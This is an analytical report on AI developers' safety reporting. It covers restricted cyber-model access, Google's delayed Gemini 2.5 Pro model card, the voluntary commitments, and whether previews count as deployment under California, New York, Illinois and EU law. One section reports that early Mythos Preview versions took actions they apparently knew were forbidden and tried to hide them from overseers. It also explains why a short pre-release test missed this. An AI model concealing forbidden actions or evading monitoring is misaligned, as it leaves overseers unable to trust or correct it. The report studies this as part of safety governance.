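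Restricted access also makes a developer's claims harder to check. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox and developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenAI, Mozilla rated the Firefox flaws as serious, which gives the first claim some outside support. But few people outside the programme can run the model to see how often it fails, how many false alarms it raises or how much expert help it needed, and independent verification was still limited at the launch.

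The most practical objection is that restricting access leaves many defenders with weaker tools than attackers have. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers make this complaint about Daybreak Blue. Attackers can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, while a defender on the Blue tier gets refusals. In OpenAI's own test on RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

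That test overstates the problem, since it measures the ability to attack, which many defenders never need. Someone reviewing code or installing a patch may not notice the difference. But the difference matters a great deal to a small firm that has found a possible flaw and wants to know whether it is serious enough to interrupt work, because the usual way to find out is to try exploiting it. Developers reply that such a firm can apply for verification, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly and fairly the companies handle applications, which can't be judged from the number of members.

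The strength of the objection also depends on what attackers can already get. A defender with a restricted version of Astra is still ahead if open-weight models are far behind, but if they are close, restricting access hurts defenders more than criminals. Anthropic's tests in June suggest that open-weight models were close for routine work at least, since Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Restricting access makes most sense for abilities that only the newest models have, and those abilities change every few months.

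### What a group of security teams can reveal about ordinary use

Even a few partners can make enough requests to give OpenAI plenty of errors to study. Suppose GPT-5.6's filters wrongly blocked one request in 1,000, and each of its 20 partners had 100 programmers sending 100 requests a day. The partners would run into 200 mistaken blocks a day. A small group of testers can also find unusual faults if they know where to look. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried OpenAI's cyber models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software used to manage electrical protection equipment. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards.

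Glasswing's partners do one kind of work. Its terms excluded nearly everything the public does with a chatbot, so reweighting could not have made the partners a representative sample of the public. In the system card, Anthropic put its tests of ordinary conversation, including those on users' wellbeing and political bias, in an appendix because they mattered less for a model that so few people would use.

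Anthropic ran into the same limit inside the company. Before it let employees use an early version of Mythos Preview in their programming tools, a small group tested the model for 24 hours. The group found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals, and Anthropic opened it to wider internal use on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In some, the model had done something it appeared to know was forbidden and tried to hide it. Anthropic's later review gave several reasons why the 24-hour test had missed this. The automated testing program struggled to imitate long working sessions, the deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures, and having only a few testers limited the variety of situations the model met.

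Outside partners who tried the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents of this kind, but that is weak reassurance. Anthropic estimated that the attempts at concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and only in earlier versions. A pilot of 10,000 interactions would have had at most a 10% chance of including even one, and the user would then have had to notice what the model was trying to hide. Anthropic found its cases largely by automatically monitoring its employees' sessions.

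A preview limited to chosen partners is even less able to reveal harm to ordinary users. In the "Impressions" section, Anthropic's staff say that Mythos Preview gives personal advice as good as a trusted friend's. When a user asked it to assess itself after a long conversation of emotional support, its reply included a warning that talking to it might satisfy people enough that they put off a conversation they needed to have with someone else. Nobody can check for that effect in a few weeks, and a security team searching for flaws in an operating system will not come across it. Fable 5 went on general release nine weeks after the Glasswing partners started work.

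## The "experimental" label and voluntary safety reporting

In April 2026 Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview, a model that only about 50 organisations could use. A year earlier Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public free of charge but published nothing about its safety tests for 22 days, because it regarded the release as experimental. Critics had no binding regulation to appeal to, so they cited promises Google had made to governments.

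### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 Google and other leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The scope is models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company need not report on a small or dated one.

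Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the date as 21 May 2024. The wording in the table comes from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Promise | Key words | Time limit |
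|---|---|---|
| White House, 6 | "publish reports" on significant new public releases | None |
| Seoul, opening | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | The next summit, in France |
| Seoul, I | Assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" | Before deployment, but for the assessment only |
| Seoul, VII | "Provide public transparency" on how the company keeps its other promises | None |
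| Seoul, VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" help to assess risks | None |

The companies therefore set a publication date only for the framework, which describes how a company will handle severe risks in general. Google met that deadline. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, it published its first framework four days before the Seoul agreement and a second version on 4 February 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris.

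Parts of the White House text hint that reports on individual models should be prompt. The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", explained as testing them and making the results public. The sixth commitment is based on the idea that people should understand the limits of the systems they use, which they can't do from a report that hasn't been published. But these passages explain the purpose of the promise, so a company that published six months late could still claim to have kept to its wording.

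Neither text mentions experimental or preview releases. The Seoul signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment, which left Google room to argue about when a model had been deployed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, notes that anyone could use the model for free from that day. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote the same week that Google's announcement did not mention safety once, and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

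TIME reports that within days Google had offered the model to all of the Gemini app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was delayed because Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, meant to reach a limited audience, collect feedback and improve before the production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card covering them at the production launch.

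On 4 April Google began selling the model to developers as a preview, still without a model card. Five days later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had also not answered their questions about whether the British or American government AI institutes had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

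Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, was about six pages long and gave more space to benchmarks and hardware than to risks. It reported results for harmful content as comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of replies to text requests that broke Google's rules fell by 3.6 percentage points, but the card doesn't give either model's rate, so readers can't tell whether it fell from 5% to about 1% or from 40% to about 36%. Google listed tests for severe risks without giving results, and promised a separate report on dangerous abilities soon. The card didn't mention outside testers.

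Google added the missing results on 28 April, in a 17-page version of the card. The card now mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. Google published a longer technical report in late June, after the stable version came out. PauseAI complained that the report did not name the testers either, and called a protest for 30 June, expecting more than 100 people.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 members of the British parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the letter's three demands are that Google define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and state which outside bodies tested each model and when.

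Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Britain's AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

### What Google had tested before the release

Google called claims that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", and a large part of its defence was that it had tested the model before anyone outside the company could use it. It probably ran some tests that early, but the timing of others is less certain.

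In the April statement to Fortune, Google said it had finished two kinds of testing before release, development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Google runs development evaluations during and after training to monitor a model's progress. In assurance evaluations, staff outside the development team check whether the model follows Google's content rules. Google tests separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

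In the first version of the card, Google listed framework tests among activities "held prior to release". By 9 May it had moved them to their own section and no longer wrote that the listed evaluations had taken place before release. The change may be only editorial. But Google also wrote in the new section that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. This suggests that Google relied at least partly on Gemini 2.0 results to assess severe risks when it released Gemini 2.5.

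Its framework allows this. If a model stays below Google's alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the higher, critical level of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro cast some doubt on this assumption because it reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It stayed below the critical level, so the safety margin worked as intended. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People had been using the model for more than a month before Google published these results.

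A reader could not have worked any of this out in March. After Google improved its automatic tests, its estimate of how many fewer violations the same March model had than Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points on text requests and fell from 4.2 to 0.8 points on requests that included images. Google warned that results from the two sets of tests were not comparable.

Google didn't clearly break the Seoul pledges by giving Britain's AI Security Institute the model late. The companies promised there that their assessments would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves them plenty of freedom. They also defined a company's home government by the location of its headquarters, so Google's is the United States government, although DeepMind is based in London. But a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company's models undergo checks by the institute and others "as part of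 our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That was misleading, because most people would take it to mean that the checks happened before release.

The strongest charge is that Google broke its promise to explain how outsiders take part. The Seoul wording allows a company to involve no outsiders, as long as it explains this. Reporters asked Google directly in April, but it didn't give a proper answer until 29 August, 157 days after the release. This promise has no deadline either, so Google could argue that it eventually kept its word, but refusing to answer a direct question for months is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

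### Whether a label can lift the duty

In a passage TIME quoted, the parliamentarians argued that calling a model experimental when anyone can use it "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". In their view, the potential for harm depends on what a model can do and who can use it, which the label doesn't change. For example, someone looking for help with a cyberattack would get the same reply whether or not the model was labelled experimental.

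There is a reasonable argument on Google's side. An early version may change within weeks, so a careful report on it could soon be out of date. A company that has to write a full report for each trial might run fewer trials or keep them secret. If an experimental release really is small, the public also has less at stake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor example for that argument, because the release was not small and the model did not change. In the revised card, Google said that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April was the experimental version of 25 March. Google had therefore considered the model too experimental for a card, then published one three weeks later for the same model. In May, Google told 9to5Google that swapping one label for the other in its app was just a name change.

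Doshi tied the card to the production launch, which came on 17 June. By then Google had replaced the March model in its API with the May version, so if it had strictly followed its stated policy, its first card would have covered a model that many early users never tried.

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, imagined a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes failed. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar comparison with cars and planes. The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, because Google could switch off a faulty model for everyone within minutes and no carmaker can do that with a car. But withdrawing a model doesn't take back instructions it has already given, and the tests for severe risks are about the harm such instructions could cause.

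Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that the April card was thin because Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The other possibility he considered was that Google had finished testing but now meant to withhold results until a model reached all its users. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a version of a model adapted for coding or security work can behave quite differently from the original.

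Bankston's second explanation is close to what Doshi had said. It would be the less alarming of the two, since a late report on a finished test does not make the model any more dangerous. But outsiders see a public model with no report in either case, so they can't tell a careful company from a careless one.

### Whether reports should be due on launch day

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, agreed that companies should share information about what their models can do but disliked the letter. He pointed out that the White House and Seoul pledges did not require a company to publish at the moment of release, so Google had not necessarily broken them. He also thought public release was a bad time to demand information, partly because he believed most of the risk comes from companies using models internally. He considered Meta and xAI much worse than Google,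 which he ranked no lower than third for publishing results.

Supporters of the letter replied that a promise to report on a model naturally means reporting while the report is still useful, and that Google could have promised a report within two months of release if it had meant something else. They had picked Google because DeepMind is in London, where British politicians have some influence, and because Google had a better reputation than Meta or xAI, so fewer people knew that it had fallen short. One of them said they were mainly worried that the delay pointed to hurried testing before release and perhaps no outside testing at all. Google's admission about the AI Security Institute supported this concern, though it doesn't establish when Apollo Research and the others received the model.

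After reading PauseAI's account of the individual promises, Stein-Perlman conceded that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about those particular commitments.

His point about internal use has since gained support. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview in its own staff's sessions, weeks before any announcement. The Seoul companies had also promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers who should receive information at that stage. This is a reason to ask for more and earlier reports, but it doesn't excuse a missing report on a model that hundreds of millions of people can already use.

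*Attaching requirements to model releases*, an essay about transparency rules, predicts that if the required work is due on launch day, companies will press their safety staff to rush it and do it badly. The essay does not treat the approach as a mistake, because a better arrangement may be hard to find. It also disfavors tying the rules to a model's first internal use, at least until AI progress speeds up sharply. In the argument over Google's letter, one participant preferred a deadline a month after release to avoid this rush.

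Google would have come close to meeting such a deadline. It published the first card after 22 days and the results on severe risks after 34. The rule would have permitted most of the delay, but Google could not have used the experimental label as a reason to wait for a production launch. A company could also publish a list, on the day of release, of the tests it had completed and the outsiders who had taken part. This takes little work if the tests exist, and with such a list Google could have answered most of the questions it faced in April.

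### Deep Research and other missing reports

OpenAI had done much the same the month before, in February 2025, when it released Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, without a system card. TIME reports that OpenAI published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's, and said it had done "rigorous safety testing" beforehand. OpenAI had given the newsletter Transformer some information about its tests on request, whereas Google did not reply before the newsletter went to press.

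OpenAI gave another reason for not reporting that April. It released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This defence fits the White House promise fairly well, since the promise covers only models beyond the current frontier, and some of OpenAI's other models, including o3, did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the company's limits, and without new results nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those limits. In the same week, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report.

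Other companies' safety reporting was also limited, though they did not rely on an "experimental" label. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still published no safety report for it by the time of the parliamentarians' letter at the end of August. Both Meta and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments.

### What changed with Gemini 3 Pro

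Google was acting differently by May 2025. It replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and published an updated model card within three days. Later that month it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. Google delayed wider access to allow "extra time" for tests of severe risks and advice from safety experts. The caution was justified, because Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached Google's critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not.

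The table gives the dates for Google's main Pro releases, with three from other companies for comparison.

| Model | First outside access | Model or system card | Results on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, experimental | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 6 May 2025, preview | By 9 May 2025 | By 9 May 2025, with some cyber tests repeated |
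| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, preview | November 2025 | November 2025, in a separate report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, preview | February 2026 | Summary only |
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | No earlier than the card |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, limited preview | With the preview | More promised for the broad release |

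Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest sign of improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company runs its full set of early warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. At least for testing, Google now treats a preview much as the parliamentarians wanted. The test results also matter more now because the models seem to have become better at hacking. On what appears to be the same set of 12 hard hacking challenges, the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

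Under the policy that Doshi described, Google might never have published a card for Gemini 3 Pro, because the model never left preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists 26 March 2026 as the date Google discontinued the model for business customers. If companies publish reports only at general availability, such models could go without any report.

The documents don't show exactly how prompt Google was. *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives November 2025 as the date of both the card and the release, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also gives only the month. A card dated this way could be four weeks late without readers being able to tell. An anonymous person who reposted the Gemini 3 Pro card on 18 November wrote that Google had put it online and then taken it down, hours before the launch. This fits with Google having finished the card by release day.

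Google has met the letter's other demands less fully. It has not adopted a public timetable for its reports. In its account of outside testing for Gemini 3 Pro, it describes the testers as "specialist independent groups" but does not name them. These groups tested an earlier version of the model, and Google used its own measurements and some limited extra testing to judge that the final version was similar enough for the results to still apply.

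Google has also become less forthcoming about the models that followed Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro went through the framework tests, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google gave only a quick summary. Google reported better results than Gemini 3 Pro's in AI research and in tests related to deception, without the supporting details. Google DeepMind's safety page, which covers framework versions up to April 2026, lists a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google relied on the Pro model's results, reasoning in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that a less capable model was unlikely to be more dangerous. That is sensible for a smaller model from the same generation if it is weaker at the dangerous tasks as well as on average.

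This reasoning matters more as Google releases models faster. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, found that by 3 September 2026 Google had released a new Flash model roughly once a month, with no new flagship in that time. At that pace, a card that arrived 22 days late would come out only shortly before the model's successor. Google's rule is to reassess a later version when Google judges that it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. Several small improvements, none large enough to trigger new tests, could add up to a model well beyond the one that Google last tested in full.

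It is unclear whether Google published the card and safety report for Gemini 4 Carbon when the first security specialists got the model on 28 October 2026, or only when it opened access more widely on 10 November.

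## Whether a preview counts as deployment under the law

Google's voluntary pledges set no deadline for a safety report on an individual model, which helped it defend the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires safety information when a developer "places" a model "on the market", and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois require it when a developer "deploys" one. Whether these laws apply to a preview depends on what those terms cover.

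### What California means by "deploy"

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning broadly capable models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying as "mak[ing] a frontier model available to a third party for use", or letting a third party modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. One outside user is enough, whether or not that user pays or the model is finished, so a developer can't avoid the definition by calling the release a preview.

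Under the law's one exception, a developer does not deploy a model by giving someone access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore hire outside biologists to test whether its model would help someone make a weapon, and publish its report on the safety tests afterward.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card. If a large developer doesn't publish, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per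 violation. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic facts but face no penalty under this law if they don't.

These requirements are modest. Google's brief account of its tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zvi Mowshowitz criticised as too thin, might satisfy a law that requires only summaries. A developer must explain how far outsiders were involved but doesn't have to name them. The report must include the model's release date but doesn't have to include its own publication date, so a reader who finds it a month later may not be able to tell whether it was published on time.

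The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Under this law, OpenAI would not have had to report that an update to GPT-4o flattered people.

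### What a preview is mainly for

The exception gives developers their best argument that a preview isn't deployment. They can say that a preview exists to collect feedback and improve the model before the finished version, which sounds a lot like "developing or evaluating". Google gave much the same explanation in 2025 for waiting to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception also refers to the purpose of making the model available, so it is natural to look at what the developer wanted rather than what its users were doing. And the legislature wrote "primary" rather than "sole", so it must have accepted that some releases with mixed purposes would fall outside the law.

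Almost every AI product collects feedback. ChatGPT still has rating buttons under its replies years after its launch. If a wish for feedback were enough, a developer could call nearly any release an evaluation, and the duty to report would mean very little. A court would have to decide whether evaluation was the release's main purpose, and the developer's conduct would be the best evidence. The court could look at whether the developer charges for the model, advertises it, limits what people do with it, or requires them to report what they find.

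Many previews look like deployment. By July 2026 Google usually charged for previews in its API and allowed customers to use them in production. A company that tells customers they can run a business on a preview will find it hard to argue that they are mainly evaluating it. Google still warned against production use of experimental models, so it has a slightly better argument for those. But the argument is weak if the company also puts the experimental model in a consumer app and advertises its benchmark scores.

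SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". Letting a developer wait months to report on a model in wide public use would work against that purpose. The critics' reading is much stronger for a free public release, though the developer's reading is often right for small groups of testers.

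### Updates during a preview

A preview may change several times before it becomes a finished product, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the spring of 2025. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a released model but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

This gives developers a lot of freedom. A company could set a high bar and release several improved previews with only one report. But it has to publish the framework that sets the bar, and if it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

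SB 53 also affects previews by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a framework promises a full set of tests before anyone outside the company gets a new model, the developer would have to run those tests before a preview, even if a court would not call the preview deployment. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes much the same testing practice. The Attorney General can enforce such a rule if a company puts it in its framework, which gives a company that wants flexibility a reason to write a vaguer one.

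### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of "deploy", including its exception for developing or evaluating the model. It also requires a transparency report before or at deployment. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' reports as identical. New York's penalties are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

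A preview that counts as deployment in California should therefore count in New York too, though New York's act has no instruction to interpret it liberally. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law, so the office could settle the question with a rule on previews. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of that state's legal definitions, but "deploy" is not one of them.

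Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Its exception covers access given mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model", where "researching" is the added word. This plainly protects a developer that lets a university study its model before release. But the research has to be about the model, so a company could not qualify just by calling a public launch a "research preview", the label OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022. A chemist who uses the model to plan experiments is not researching the model, and neither is a student who asks it for help with an essay.

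It's less clear when the duty to report begins in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that the rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The duty to publish a transparency report is in the same section as those rules but has no start date of its own, so, read literally, it applies from 2027. A developer could argue that the duty starts in 2028, because the report has to summarise risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until then. This argument is weaker for the basic facts in the report, such as the release date and intended uses, which don't depend on a framework. The start date may not matter much in practice, because a developer that releases a model across the United States will need a report for California anyway.

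New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. From 2027, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developing a model is enough to trigger this requirement, so labeling a release a preview can't delay it. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the laws do not require it to describe how safe any model is.

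### Duties that start before any release

The three state laws also cover models that no outsider has used. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, even if they have not deployed the model. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but 24 hours in all three if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Anthropic saw early versions of Mythos Preview attempt concealment while only its own staff were using them, but such behaviour counts as an incident only if it also shows "materially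 increased catastrophic risk".

The laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This ban covers a preview from its first day, even if it turns out that the developer doesn't have to report on it. A large developer could be penalized if its spokesperson wrongly told reporters that outside experts had tested a preview for dangerous abilities before launch, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

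### Placing a model on the market in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of the model there. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

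A free preview can therefore count, provided the developer is acting commercially, as Google surely was when it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to users of its app. The word "first" also means that if a preview is a model's first supply to EU users, the duties begin then, rather than at general availability. A developer can postpone them by excluding EU users, for example by limiting the preview to partners in the United States.

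The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it interprets these terms. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API, as a download, through a cloud service, or inside a chatbot on a website. Companies usually run public previews in these ways, and the examples depend on how people get the model, not on how finished it is. The guidelines also treat later versions that a company develops from the same large training run as the same model. A company that updates a model during a preview would therefore usually update its existing documents, whereas California might require a new report. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

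### The EU's exceptions for testing

Developers can point to two exceptions in the AI Act. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

Both exceptions cover only what happens before market placement, so neither settles whether supplying a preview is itself market placement. If it is, the exceptions no longer apply. The Act's recitals, the introductory notes that courts use to interpret it, also describe the first exception more narrowly, as covering models used for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping. A company that also wants customers and publicity from its preview would not meet that test, although it might meet California's "primary purpose" test.

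Article 2(8) ends with the sentence "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The 2026 amendments left this sentence unchanged, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. Trying out an unfinished model on the public sounds like testing in real-world conditions, so critics could argue that a preview falls within the Act for this reason alone.

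This argument goes too far. The exclusion's limit brings real-world tests under the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models apply only to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. Critics would still have to show that releasing a preview does that. The Act also defines "testing in real-world conditions" as testing an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, and not a model, so a developer could argue that the limit has little to do with models.

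The same definition gives critics a better argument, though. Under it, a company can test an AI system on real people without this counting as placing it on the market, but only if the test meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. Article 57 covers tests under a regulator's supervision. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems and normally requires participants' informed consent. Since the EU's legislators set such conditions for testing ordinary AI products, they probably did not mean to let the makers of the most powerful models test on the public without any conditions.

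### What EU providers must then do

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

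The public sees little of this. Under Article 53, the regulator can see the technical documents, but the public has no right to them, even to learn how a preview did on its safety tests. California's law requires less detail than the EU requires for its regulator, but makes it available to everyone.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document that shows providers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model with systemic risk by the time it places the model on the market. The report covers the company's assessment of the risks and its reasons for thinking them acceptable. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can send the full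 report up to 15 working days late, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. Google took about as long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

A company that knows its model will meet the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission "without delay", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Because the main threshold is the amount of computing used in training, the company may have to do so before it has a model to preview.

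Developers will sometimes want a preview to count as placing a model on the market. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. A company that opened a public preview in July 2025 and declared the model generally available that September would have until the 2027 deadline if the preview counted, but would have had to comply from September if it didn't. If the company claimed the extra time, it could hardly argue later that its other previews weren't on the market.

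### Five kinds of release

The table applies the definitions to five common kinds of release. It assumes a large developer and a model large enough to fall under all four laws, and treats the New York and Illinois laws as already in force.

| Release | Deployment under the state laws? | Market placement in the EU? | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff | No, but the developer must send risk summaries to the state | Usually not | Whether a service for customers depends on the model |
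| A handful of contracted evaluators | No | Probably not | Whether the evaluators also use the model for their own work |
| Gated preview for partners | Yes, if they mainly use it for their own work | Probably, if any partner is in the EU | Whether the partners are customers or testers |
| Opt-in alpha with 5,000 consumers | Unclear | Probably, if EU users can join | Whether feedback is the main purpose |
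| Free public "experimental" release | Almost certainly | Almost certainly, if EU users have access | Whether the label shows that the release is a test |

Internal use is the simplest case under the state laws, because no third party has the model. According to the EU AI Act's recitals, the rules for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose staff use a new model to write code is probably exempt, but one that uses it internally to decide which customers to ban may not be.

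Contracted evaluators fit the state exceptions almost perfectly. EU law is less explicit, but under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, handing over pre-production units for testing doesn't count as placing them on the market. A developer could lose this protection by letting a testing firm keep the model for the firm's ordinary business.

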